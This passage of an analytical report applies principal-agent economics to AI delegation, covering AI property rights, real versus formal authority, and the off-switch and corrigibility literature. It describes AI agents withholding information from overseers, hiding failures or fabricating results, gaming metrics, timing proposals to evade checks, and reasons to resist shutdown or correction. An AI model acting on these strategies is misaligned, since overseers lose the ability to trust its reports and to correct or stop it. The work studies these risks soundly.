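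A court can still act through the people around an AI system, for example by ordering a data centre to switch off a machine or a bank to freeze an account. Any AI system needs computing power, whatever its goal, and Salib and Goldstein point out that people own all the computers. Such orders work as long as people know where the weights are running and control the machines. If a system copies itself elsewhere, or a thief takes the weights, the owner keeps the legal title but loses the power to exclude others from using the system, which is how Hart and Moore define ownership.

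Even with perfect enforcement, the theory ranks arrangements by total surplus, not by whether people stay in control. If the manager in the worked case were an AI system with its own goals, the same calculation would still favor giving it the mine. If we counted only what people receive, the plant should own the mine, because the plant gets about 1.41 as owner and 0.49 if the manager owns it. A human manager could compensate the plant for the difference with a payment at the start, but an AI system without money could not.

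Aghion and Bolton's 1992 model fits this situation better. In Hart's account, a manager gets benefits from running a company that she cannot pass on, such as the satisfaction of pursuing her vision, and she is too poor to buy the investor's consent. Under some assumptions, it is then best for the manager to have control when those benefits matter more than profit, and for the investor to have it when profit matters more, as it often does in bad times. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found venture capital contracts like this, in which the investor may take over the board if a start-up's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. The pump company could let its agent order freely until late deliveries pass a set number, and then return every decision to the head of purchasing. But this rule is only useful if the agent gives up control at that point.

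### Should AI systems own property?

Salib and Goldstein propose giving legal rights to future AI systems that have roughly human ability, goals that differ from people's, and enough foresight to plan around what people will do. Their reason is safety, not the systems' welfare. An owner has a strong incentive to delete or retrain such a system, which gives the system an incentive to stop the owner, and other people would probably take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks (tries to disempower the other permanently) or leaves the other alone.

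| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| People leave AI systems alone | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each get 1,000, instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. The numbers are arbitrary, but the result depends on how they rank, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible.

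A right not to be deleted would not reliably help. In one version of the game, it lets people exploit AI systems while leaving the systems 1,500, and the systems obey because fighting would bring them only 1,000. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists. The systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. People also give something up each time they honour the right, so an AI system would have reason to doubt that they will.

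Trade benefits both sides. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. Neither side could rely on a promise never to attack, because no court would remain to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small exchanges. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 exchanges give each side more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Under current law, the system's owner could confiscate the computing time or forbid the deal. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them.

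They write that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, but their own figures don't support this. If one side expects an attack, attacking still gives it 1,000 and trading gives it nothing, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust, which is easier to solve but can still end in conflict.

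In the model, a gain in the distant future also counts as much as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges are needed, but if the discount is steep enough, no number of exchanges will make peace worthwhile. If each side values the next exchange at a fraction d of the present one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If exchanges are daily, the two sides can discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer peace, but if exchanges are monthly, the limit is below 1 per cent a year.

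People must also have something to sell. Once they have traded away the resources that AI systems value more than people do, peace depends on AI systems wanting their labour. Salib and Goldstein argue that a system that is better at everything may still gain by leaving some tasks to people, because its own time is worth more on other tasks. This argument from comparative advantage shows that some trade can remain worthwhile, but not that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AI system would gain more from trading with people than from taking what they own.

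Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence about people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These studies make it plausible that trade reduces conflict between groups that need each other, but none of the groups studied could copy itself or expect its abilities to outgrow the other's.

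The proposal would also directly reduce human control. If an AI system can sue over its own destruction, its owner can no longer delete it at will, and a shutdown might lead to a claim for damages. Owning property would also let the system accumulate computing power, which could make a later attack easier. Salib and Goldstein accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways, and regard these rights as a foundation for laws that would impose duties on AI systems. The proposal makes most sense if owners would soon lose the power to shut such systems down anyway, because otherwise it gives up a form of control that still works.

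### Who controls an agent inside someone else's platform?

*Delegation Rights* applies property-rights theory to a question companies already face: should the user or the platform decide whether an AI agent may operate the user's account? The user, the agent's provider and the platform all invest before they know how they will share the gains. The user sets up her workflow, the provider adapts its agent to the site, and the platform builds security and infrastructure.

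The three then divide the gains by the Shapley value, a bargaining rule that gives each party the average of what it adds to the group across every order in which the parties could join. Suppose that full cooperation is worth 60, the user and the platform could produce 30 without the agent, and the provider and the platform could produce 12 without the user. If the platform can ban agents, the user and the provider can produce nothing without it, so the platform receives 27, the user 21 and the provider 12. If the user has a protected right to delegate, and she and the provider could produce 24 without the platform, the platform receives 19, the user 25 and the provider 16. The user and the provider now keep more of what their work creates, so they have more reason to do it.

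A protected right also has a drawback, because the provider does not bear all the harm its agent may do through fraud, leaks of private data or heavy traffic. In the model, the provider receives only a third of the benefit from reducing that harm, so it invests too little in safety. *Delegation Rights* therefore proposes certifying agents against a verifiable standard, such as acting only with the user's permission, keeping records and respecting limits on traffic. The platform could refuse any agent that failed the standard, but could not refuse one that met it merely for being automated.

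How much protection users should have depends on the platform. A shopping agent mainly saves its user time, while an agent in a messaging app also reads messages from the user's friends, who never agreed to that. The model gives no general threshold between these cases. It also uses a single number for the provider's investment in skill and safety, so it cannot separate their effects. All the players in the model are people or firms, and the agent has no goals of its own. This assumption lets the theory apply with few changes, but it leaves out the question of whether the agent will obey the user who authorised it.

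One of the disputes that *Delegation Rights* uses as an example has since reached a federal appeals court. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, for letting an agent shop in customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon complained of security risks, and Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep its advertising in front of customers (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). A district judge banned the agent from Amazon's systems in March 2026, relying on a precedent that lets a platform revoke an outside company's access even if users consent (Mondaq, *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform*).

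The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the outcome depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers under a federal anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers send it instructions without contacting Amazon directly. The court held on this evidence that the user was accessing Amazon, with the agent's help. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

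The ruling weakens the platform's veto without giving users a right to delegate. The court was reviewing a preliminary ban under a hacking statute. It sent the case back for further proceedings and gave AI agents no general immunity. Amazon also objected that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, because identification would have let Amazon block it. An agent's technical design may matter as much as the user's permission. If the pump company's agent worked through a browser on the company's own computer, the company would be in a similar position to Comet's users. If the agent logged in to suppliers' sites from its provider's servers, a court might decide that the provider was accessing them.

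## When does an informed subordinate decide in practice?

In the coal case, the plant's owner and the mine's manager both understood the ash problem by the time they bargained over it. In many decisions, one side knows more than the other, as when the head of purchasing approved the seal order without a price forecast. In Aghion and Tirole's model of such decisions, the right to decide affects how hard each side works to get information, and what they learn determines whose choice prevails.

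### Two people and an unknown project

A principal hires an agent to look for a project and carry it out. There are at least three candidates, which look identical at the start, and the two can carry out at most one. Each project gives the principal a profit and the agent a private benefit, such as perks, new skills, a chance to show ability, or less tedious work. In the pump company, the project might be the choice of a supplier for a new valve, and the AI agent's private benefit would be whatever its training taught it to favour, such as quick answers from the supplier. Doing nothing gives both sides zero. For each side, at least one project is so bad that, if that side couldn't tell the projects apart, it would rather do nothing than pick at random.

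The principal's favourite project gives her a profit of B, and the agent's favourite gives him a benefit of b. Congruence measures how much each side gains from the other's favourite. On average, the agent's favourite gives the principal αB and the principal's favourite gives the agent βb, where α and β are above 0 and no higher than 1. In the simplest case, the principal and the agent each gain only from their own favourite and get nothing from any other project worth considering. α and β then both equal the probability that the two sides have the same favourite.

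Neither side knows the payoffs at first. The principal chooses a probability E of learning all of them, and the agent chooses a probability e. Whoever fails learns nothing. Effort reduces the principal's utility by gP(E) and the agent's by gA(e), and each extra unit of probability reduces it by more than the one before.

The parties cannot describe the projects in advance, so their contract specifies only who will have the right to choose. Both then look for information at the same time. The party without the right shares as much or as little of its information as it likes, and the party with the right chooses. In the basic version, the agent earns a fixed wage, so his only reason to search is his private benefit.

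Suppose that the principal keeps formal authority. If she learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite. If only the agent does, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither does, nothing happens. The payoffs are:

Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

The principal approves because the proposal brings her αB on average, more than the zero she would get by refusing, and because she might pick a disastrous project if she chose for herself. The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

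Each side searches until the next unit of probability costs as much as it brings in. When the principal learns the payoffs she gains B, but she gives up the αB that the agent's proposal would have brought her with probability e. When the agent learns them he gains b, but only if the principal has learned nothing. Writing g′ for the cost of the next unit, the conditions are:

(1 − αe)B = g′P(E)

(1 − E)b = g′A(e)

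The principal puts more effort into investigating projects when more is at stake, and less when the agent is likely to know the answer or to want what she wants. The agent searches less when the principal searches more, because she will replace his preferred project with her own whenever she can. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring. A tax inspector looks for something that both sides already know to be wrong, and more inspection makes people behave better. In their model, nobody knows in advance which project is right, and a superior who investigates everything leaves her subordinate little reason to investigate.

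The principal could also give the agent the right to choose. He then picks his favourite whenever he knows it, and takes her suggestion when only she has one:

Principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − gP(E)

Agent: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − gA(e)

The conditions become (1 − e)B = g′P(E) and (1 − βE)b = g′A(e). The agent works harder because nobody can overrule him, and the principal works less because her knowledge matters only when he has none. For given levels of effort, the two arrangements lead to different outcomes only when both sides know the payoffs.

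### How a principal can gain by controlling less

Let B = b = 1 and α = β = 0.5, so that the agent's favourite is also the principal's half the time. The principal's search costs E² and the agent's costs ke²/2, where k measures how hard it is for the agent to find things out. A more capable agent has a lower k. The conditions reduce to 2E = 1 − 0.5e and ke = 1 − E, which gives e = 0.5/(k − 0.25).

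| k | Agent knows (e) | Principal knows (E) | Agent decides | Neither knows | Principal's payoff | Her payoff if she gives the right away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

As the agent becomes more capable, his share of the decisions rises from about a sixth to two-thirds. The principal makes fewer decisions but is better off, because the two of them now rarely miss a project for lack of information, and the project he prefers is worth 0.5 to her on average. Her gain comes entirely from congruence. If α were zero, a more capable agent would not benefit her, and she would get 0.25 at every value of k.

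The last column shows why a principal might give the agent the right to decide. At k = 1, an agent with that right would learn the payoffs for certain, and the principal could stop looking and collect 0.50. With the least capable agent, the extra effort is too small to make up for her loss of control. The most capable agent works hard enough without the right, so she does better to keep it and sometimes overrule him.

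At k = 1 the principal could also get 0.50 instead of 0.44 by keeping the right to decide, if she could commit to learning nothing. The agent would then search until he was certain of the answer. But he would not believe her, because once he has done the work, she gains by looking for herself.

### When a bad proposal does harm

In this model the agent's favourite never hurts the principal, but the three-year seal contract could hurt the pump company, which might redesign the pump and be left paying for seals it can't use. Suppose a good proposal gains the principal B, a bad one loses her L, and she believes a proposal is good with probability p. The expected value of approving it is pB − (1 − p)L, so without better information she should approve only if p is greater than L/(B + L). If the contract saves $30,000 when it works out and loses $120,000 when it doesn't, the threshold is 0.8. For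 an order of standard screws, where a mistake loses as much as a good choice saves, it is 0.5.

Who decides in practice depends on what the principal believes about the agent, whether or not she is right. Suppose the head of purchasing thinks that 90 per cent of the agent's long contracts are good, when the true figure is 60 per cent. She approves them all, and the company loses $30,000 on the average contract. Had she known the true figure, she would have refused them all, and the agent would have had no real authority over long contracts. Her mistaken trust gives the agent as much real authority as justified trust would. An overseer can also make the opposite mistake of underrating a good system, and she then loses the benefit of its information.

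In a footnote on harmful projects, Aghion and Tirole find that a principal who knows nothing can still make some use of her veto. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal is not the harmful one. This works only when the proof is what economists call hard information, which she can check as soon as she sees it, and fails when it is soft information, which she has to take on trust. The head of purchasing can demand the supplier's signed price list, but she cannot check the agent's forecast of how many seals the company will need in the third year, and the value of the contract depends on that forecast.

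*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a principal who doesn't know whether an AI system wants to help or harm her. In one example, 40 per cent of patients need a treatment. Treating one of them scores +1 and treating anyone else scores −1, so without further information it is best to treat nobody, which scores zero. The AI system then learns one more fact about each patient, which divides them into groups of 40 and 60 per cent, and reports how the fact relates to the need for treatment. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this, and the score is 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile system reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody else does. Nobody can detect the lie, because the report agrees with the known 40 per cent. The doctors treat the larger group, none of whom need it, and score −0.6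 per patient. If the choice is between sharing this fact with the system and sharing nothing, the principal should share it only if she gives the good outcome a probability above 0.6. This is the L/(B + L) rule with B = 0.4 and L = 0.6.

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, an overseer can limit the damage by choosing what the system learns. If only 25 per cent of patients need treatment and the system learns a fact that singles out 1 per cent of all patients, it can cause unneeded treatment for at most that 1 per cent, because no report consistent with the known figures could justify treating the rest. The overseer can therefore restrict an AI system's real authority without understanding the decision, though an honest system will then help only 1 per cent of patients. The calculation compares a perfectly helpful system with a perfectly hostile one. A rule designed for the hostile system would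 probably be too strict for a purchasing agent that merely favours fast replies.

The threshold varies with the stakes, so the scope of delegation should too. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model. A principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision to an AI system only if its values are almost the same as hers. Handing over a particular type of problem can be rational even with moderate misalignment, provided the system is accurate enough or can do enough that she can't. For example, the pump company can sensibly leave decisions about screws to an agent that it wouldn't trust with a three-year contract.

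### What a subordinate tells his superior

Aghion and Tirole also suppose that, before he makes a proposal, the agent has some information that would make the principal's own search easier, such as a shortlist of projects worth examining. If he shares it, the probability E that she learns the payoffs rises. He can expect βb from her favourite project if she learns them and eb from his own if she doesn't. Each unit added to E therefore changes his expected payoff by (β − e)b, so he gains from informing her only if β is greater than e.

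In the example β is 0.5, so half of the principal's favourites suit the agent. The least capable agent has an e of 0.29 and gains by handing over the shortlist, because he will probably find nothing himself and may like what she picks. The other two have an e of 0.67 and 0.91 and do better to keep quiet, so the principal gets help only from the least capable agent.

Giving the agent formal authority removes this problem in the basic model. He then uses the principal's knowledge only when he has none of his own, so it can only benefit him, and he shares the shortlist. The principal's right to overrule therefore discourages a subordinate from sharing information, most strongly when their interests diverge. But a subordinate can share more than an independent agent would if the two sides' interests are closely aligned and sharing takes some effort. An independent agent who is almost sure to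 find the answer himself won't bother to share, while a subordinate may want the principal to know enough to choose well.

The silent subordinate fits a recent definition of scheming, even though he tells no lies. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines scheming as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping relevant information to serve a goal that conflicts with what the principal intended. It argues that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring if an AI agent has its own goal, has private information and knows that people are overseeing it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the same theory to warn that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off. If the purchasing agent finds 40 suppliers of seals and shows the head of purchasing three, she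 makes the final choice, but the agent has already eliminated the other 37.

Rubber-stamping also depends on the assumption that an agent who has found nothing admits it. In the model he does, because a project picked at random might hurt him as well, so a proposal is evidence that he knows something.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents admit failure in this way. They gave 11 language models 200 tasks and sabotaged the conditions, for example by disabling the tool for reading the file that contained the answer. When the models couldn't open the file, even the best of them, GPT-4.1, gave an answer without reporting the problem in 27.5 per cent of cases, and Kimi K2 did so in 97.5 per cent. When the task was to download a document, some agents wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. Changing the prompt to discourage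 this helped only a little.

Guo and colleagues count any failure that the agent leaves out of its report as deception, so their figures don't establish a motive, and newer models may behave differently. But such omissions undermine rubber-stamping whatever the motive. Suppose an agent knows the answer two-thirds of the time, and 90 per cent of its informed proposals are good. A principal with a threshold of 0.8 should approve them. If the agent also invents a proposal in the remaining third of cases, and one in five of these is good, only 67 per cent of all its proposals are good. If she cannot tell the invented proposals from the rest, she should refuse them all, including the informed ones she would otherwise approve.

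### Other sources of real authority

The simplest way for a subordinate to gain real authority is for his superior to have too much to do. Aghion and Tirole let one principal supervise several identical agents, with a search cost that depends on her total effort. In the example with k = 1, going from one agent to five cuts her chance of learning the payoffs of any one agent's projects from 33 to 5 per cent, and each agent decides 90 per cent of the time instead of 44. Her payoff per agent, before any fixed cost of employing him, still rises from 0.44 to 0.49, because agents who expect less interference search harder.

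Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best firm is always overloaded, in the sense that one more employee would lose money if he had no effect on how hard the others worked. The agents would not believe a manager who promised to stay uninformed, but they can see that an overloaded one has no time to check their work. She would be better off taking that time off, but they would expect her to use it to check on them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can handle, to AI and calls for research into how many agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. It is concerned with how well the expert can check the agents, whereas in the economic model the manager benefits partly from checking poorly, because her subordinates then work harder.

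Urgency works in a similar way. Suppose the principal investigates only after receiving a proposal, and each day of delay costs a day's profit from a product that will soon be obsolete. The shorter the product's life, the sooner she gives up and approves, and if she trusts the agent enough, she doesn't investigate at all. An agent who favours a proposal she would dislike may therefore have a reason to submit it late, although the lateness might itself make her suspicious. If the seal supplier's discount expires at five o'clock, the principal has much less time to check it when the purchasing agent raises it at half past four than when the agent raises it in the morning.

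A superior may also let a subordinate have his way even when she knows better. If she deals with a series of agents, she can build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters, so that they keep up their effort on the rest. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy made this kind of promise central in *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999). They argued that formal authority stays at the top because a boss can always reverse a subordinate, so she can delegate decisions only informally, by promising not to overrule him. She keeps that promise as long as she values the future relationship more than getting her way today, and what she knows affects how tempted she is to break it.

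A principal who has promised not to interfere is tempted to break her promise only if she sees a better project than the agent's, but the temptation can then be strong. In the example with k = 1, each project is worth 0.50 to her if she makes the promise and 0.44 if she doesn't. Suppose she discovers that the agent's current project will bring her nothing and that another would bring her 1. Overruling him gains her 1 now but loses her about 0.06 on every later project, so she does better by keeping the promise only if she expects at least 18 more projects.

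Performance pay raises the agent's real authority. If he earns a bonus when the principal profits, he searches harder and more often has something to propose. The principal then has less reason to investigate, so she overrules him less often. If the bonus is worth more to him than his private benefit, he always recommends her favourite, and she loses only the bonus by letting him decide. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through strict budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention, but was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

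Having several principals can increase or reduce the agent's real authority. If partners share the profit, each has less to gain from investigating, and with a search cost like the one in the example, they learn less between them than a single owner would. If that cost rises very steeply, many partners who each investigate a little may together learn more than a single owner. When the principals want different things, it is more likely that one of them will block a proposal, but the agent may be able to play them off against each other.

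These influences make real authority hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole point out that subordinates don't propose what they expect a superior to reject, so how often she overrules them is an unreliable measure. If the head of purchasing vetoes two of every thousand orders the agent proposes, the agent's goals may match hers, it may have learned what she catches, or she may know too little to object.

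### Does an AI system need a reason to look?

Aghion and Tirole give two reasons for handing formal authority to a subordinate. The first is that a person may refuse a job, or demand more pay, unless he can make the decisions he cares about, such as what to wear to work. This reason does not apply to an AI system, which can be put to work without accepting a job offer. The second is that authority encourages the subordinate to take initiative, and it is less clear whether this applies to AI.

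The argument for an ignorant principal depends on the condition (1 − E)b = g′A(e), under which the agent searches less if he expects her to know the answer. A trained system might search equally hard whatever she knows. Suppose that an AI agent in the example with k = 1 learns the payoffs two-thirds of the time regardless. Ignorance and overload then both lower the principal's payoff. If she stops looking, it falls from 0.44 to 0.33, instead of rising to 0.50. If she takes on five such agents, her payoff for each falls to 0.36, instead of rising to 0.49.

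An AI system that always knew the payoffs, at no cost to anyone, would still make most of the decisions. The principal would do best to learn the payoffs a quarter of the time and let the system decide the other three-quarters. Her payoff would be 0.56, more than with any of the human agents. The incentive argument gives her a reason to accept being ignorant, but real authority comes from the difference in knowledge, so it passes to a well-informed AI system whether or not the system needs encouragement.

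Effort still costs money, and *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an agent who chooses how much to buy. The agent does a job by picking a language model and an effort level, such as a budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The principal sees neither choice and pays the agent a share of the result's value. Quality rises with effort but levels off, and the agent switches to a different language model once its share passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their contract model to pairs of real language models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. When simple learning algorithms played the principal and the agent, they settled close to the predicted choices.

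The pump company's position therefore depends on who pays for the computing. If the company runs the language model itself, it buys e directly by setting the token budget. If it pays a provider a fixed sum per order, the provider saves money by using a cheaper model or a smaller budget, and the company can't easily detect this. The problem of effort then returns, this time between two firms, and the company can use the old remedies, such as paying by results.

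Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to incentives, using a game in which one agent can pay to discover a hidden danger in another agent's decision. In the most controlled version, the agent could either collect a reward of 0.35 for its own task or give that up and pay a fee to find the danger, which guaranteed success for the team. Team success was worth 1, and Malenfant varied the agent's share of it. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 in total to find the danger, so it profits only if its share is above 45 per cent, although the team always gains.

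Three of the five models tested this way followed that boundary closely. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was slightly too small and always paid when its share was slightly larger than necessary. Nemotron-3 Ultra followed the boundary almost as closely. These models gathered information when they gained by doing so, as a person would under the economic theory. Anthropic's Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the cases where it lost by doing so. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3 per cent of such cases but otherwise followed the boundary. Both understood the payoffs perfectly, and in some of their stated reasons they put the other agent's safety first.

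The researcher assigned the payoffs, so the experiment measures how faithfully a model pursues a stated objective and may be a poor guide to what it would do without one. Behaviour also varied with the set-up. When the agents played the whole game with each other, Fable 5 paid the fee in 55.6 per cent of cases when it was zero and never when it was 0.40. A company would have to test its AI agent on the kind of work it will do to find out whether it will search without a reason.

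Malenfant also found that an agent can seem informed without having gathered the information. An automatic method rewrote the prompt for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its score. Team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which the model paid to find the danger fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The new prompt relied on a pattern in the game, in which the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant broke the pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. An overseer who judged this agent by its results would have trusted it and discovered her mistake only after conditions changed.

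### What the system believes about its overseer

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the theory is still useful for understanding AI systems that can act strategically. In work on human control, a robot usually predicts when people will intervene from their past interventions. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that the robot's beliefs about what people know also matter. Suppose the head of purchasing has never vetoed a long contract, because she had no price forecast, and she has just bought one. A system that only counts past vetoes will expect none next month, but one that knows about the forecast will expect some and may change what it proposes or what it tells her.

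The communication condition shows why this matters even for a system that searches without encouragement. A subordinate gains from informing his superior only if β is greater than e. For a system that always knows the answer, e is 1, so it never gains by informing its overseer, and it loses unless her preferred option is always as good for it as its own. When information is free, the overseer doesn't need to reward initiative, but the system's motive for silence is strongest. The condition describes a system that pursues its own objective and sees the overseer's knowledge as a threat to that objective. A system built to report everything would not act on this motive.

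A subordinate that shares its overseer's goals may still decide without asking. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues study an AI system and a person who want the same outcome but see different things. If the system sees everything the person sees, they can achieve the best possible result without the system ever asking her. If she sees everything the system sees, it can always ask first without worsening the result. Between these extremes, giving the person better information never worsens the best result they can achieve together, but it can lead the system to ask her less often. An overseer who learns more may therefore get better outcomes while making fewer of the decisions.

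Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this creates a problem for designers, since people need information to oversee a system, but their having it may change how the system behaves. They leave open whether people could hold information about a robot's performance that the robot ignores. The pump company could audit a random sample of orders without telling the agent which ones, but a capable agent could still work out that audits take place.

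Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest treating a system's willingness to ask for human input as a signal. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 account of education, in which able people earn qualifications to prove their ability because less able people don't find them worth the effort and expense. Human intervention should likewise be worse for a misaligned system, since people will replace more of the actions it would have chosen. But a system could easily exploit a count of requests. The purchasing agent could ask about every box of screws, where it and the company agree, and sign the three-year contracts without asking. They think a more complex design might take account of what the system asks about. The head of purchasing would then also need a record of the decisions that the agent never brought to her, from a source that the agent does not control.

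## Would a capable AI leave its off switch working?

An overseer can act on what she learns about her AI system's decisions only if the system still obeys her. Economists assume in their models that a superior can overrule a subordinate, but a capable AI system might be able to block an order to stop. Computer scientists and philosophers have therefore asked what reasons such a system would have to leave its off switch working. Since 2025, several teams have also tested whether existing AI systems stop when told to.

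### Why a fixed objective gives a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose the purchasing agent has one fixed objective, to keep every part in stock at the lowest cost, and can foresee the effects of what it does. If the head of purchasing shuts it down, it can't place any more orders, and its objective will be met less well. It therefore has a reason to keep running, although nobody gave it a wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it's dead.

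The same reasoning applies to correction. Soares and colleagues consider a system that maximises one goal and then learns that its programmers meant to give it another. Changing goals would be worse by the standard of its current goal, so the system has a reason to prevent the change even though it knows what the programmers wanted.

"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) lists five conditions that a corrigible system with a shutdown button should meet. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, and so should any program it builds. The system should have no reason to prevent a press or to cause one, and it should otherwise pursue its ordinary task.

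An obvious design rewards the system for its task while nobody has pressed the button, and for shutting down once somebody has. The difficulty is setting the shutdown reward. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50 per cent. By doing the task slightly worse, so that it is worth only 9, the system can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent. Its expected rewards are then:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
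|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

If the shutdown reward is too small, the system tries to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the system tries to get itself shut down, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might deliberately cause harm to make the programmers press the button. If the reward is exactly 10, the system leaves the button alone, but only because it is indifferent to being shut down, so it has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five conditions.

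Penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button do not remove the motive either. A system that expects to lose its goal still gains by misleading its programmers, and a penalty gives it a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build a system that never looks for such loopholes.

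Philosophers disagree about how widely this argument applies. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system may have several goals, and that respect for people's wishes may outweigh what it gains by staying on. He mainly asks whether people could stop a system about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Such a catastrophe would set back many goals, so a system with one of those goals would have its own reason to stop.

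Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a mathematical argument about whether a system would avoid shutdown in situations it never met in training. For any reward function that would lead the system to shut down in such a situation, swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for some state the system could return to repeatedly produces a second reward function. Under this second function, the system will prefer to stay on if it cares enough about the future. Both functions fit the training equally well, because they differ only in states that training never covered. The more such states there are, the larger the share of possible reward functions that favour staying on.

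Thorstad objects to treating all these reward functions as equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, and trained models also carry what they have learned into new situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing how an agent would behave under most variations of its goals reveals little about how it will behave with the goals it has. These objections do not remove the purchasing agent's motive, but they show that other motives could outweigh it.

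### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the system a different objective. It tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It has three options for a proposed action: take it at once, bypassing the person's control; tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the system off; or switch itself off. The system and the person both score whatever the action is worth to her if it goes ahead, and zero if it doesn't. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, congruence is perfect, so any conflict over the switch comes from what each side knows or believes.

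Suppose the person always makes the right choice. She then lets the system go ahead only when the action is good for her, and otherwise stops it and prevents a loss. Waiting for her decision is therefore never worse than acting without it, and it is strictly better if the system thinks the action could be either good or bad. For the same reason, free information never harms someone making a decision alone. The argument depends on the person's choice reflecting what is good for her. If the switch were instead tripped by lightning, which was as likely to strike during a good action as during a bad one, the system would do better to decide for itself.

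People also make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 or −10, and the person makes the wrong choice at a rate of ε, whichever it is. Let p be the probability the system gives to the action being good. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 10(2p − 1). If the system waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake:

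10p(1 − ε) − 10(1 − p)ε = 10(p − ε)

When p is above one half, waiting is better than acting as long as ε is below 1 − p, the error rate the system would expect if it followed its own best guess. So it defers to anyone it expects to make fewer mistakes than it would.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | System waits if her error rate is below |
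|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

A more confident system tolerates fewer human errors. An overseer who is wrong 10 per cent of the time keeps her veto over a system that is 80 per cent sure its action is right but loses it over one that is 95 per cent sure, even though both systems aim to do what is best for her.

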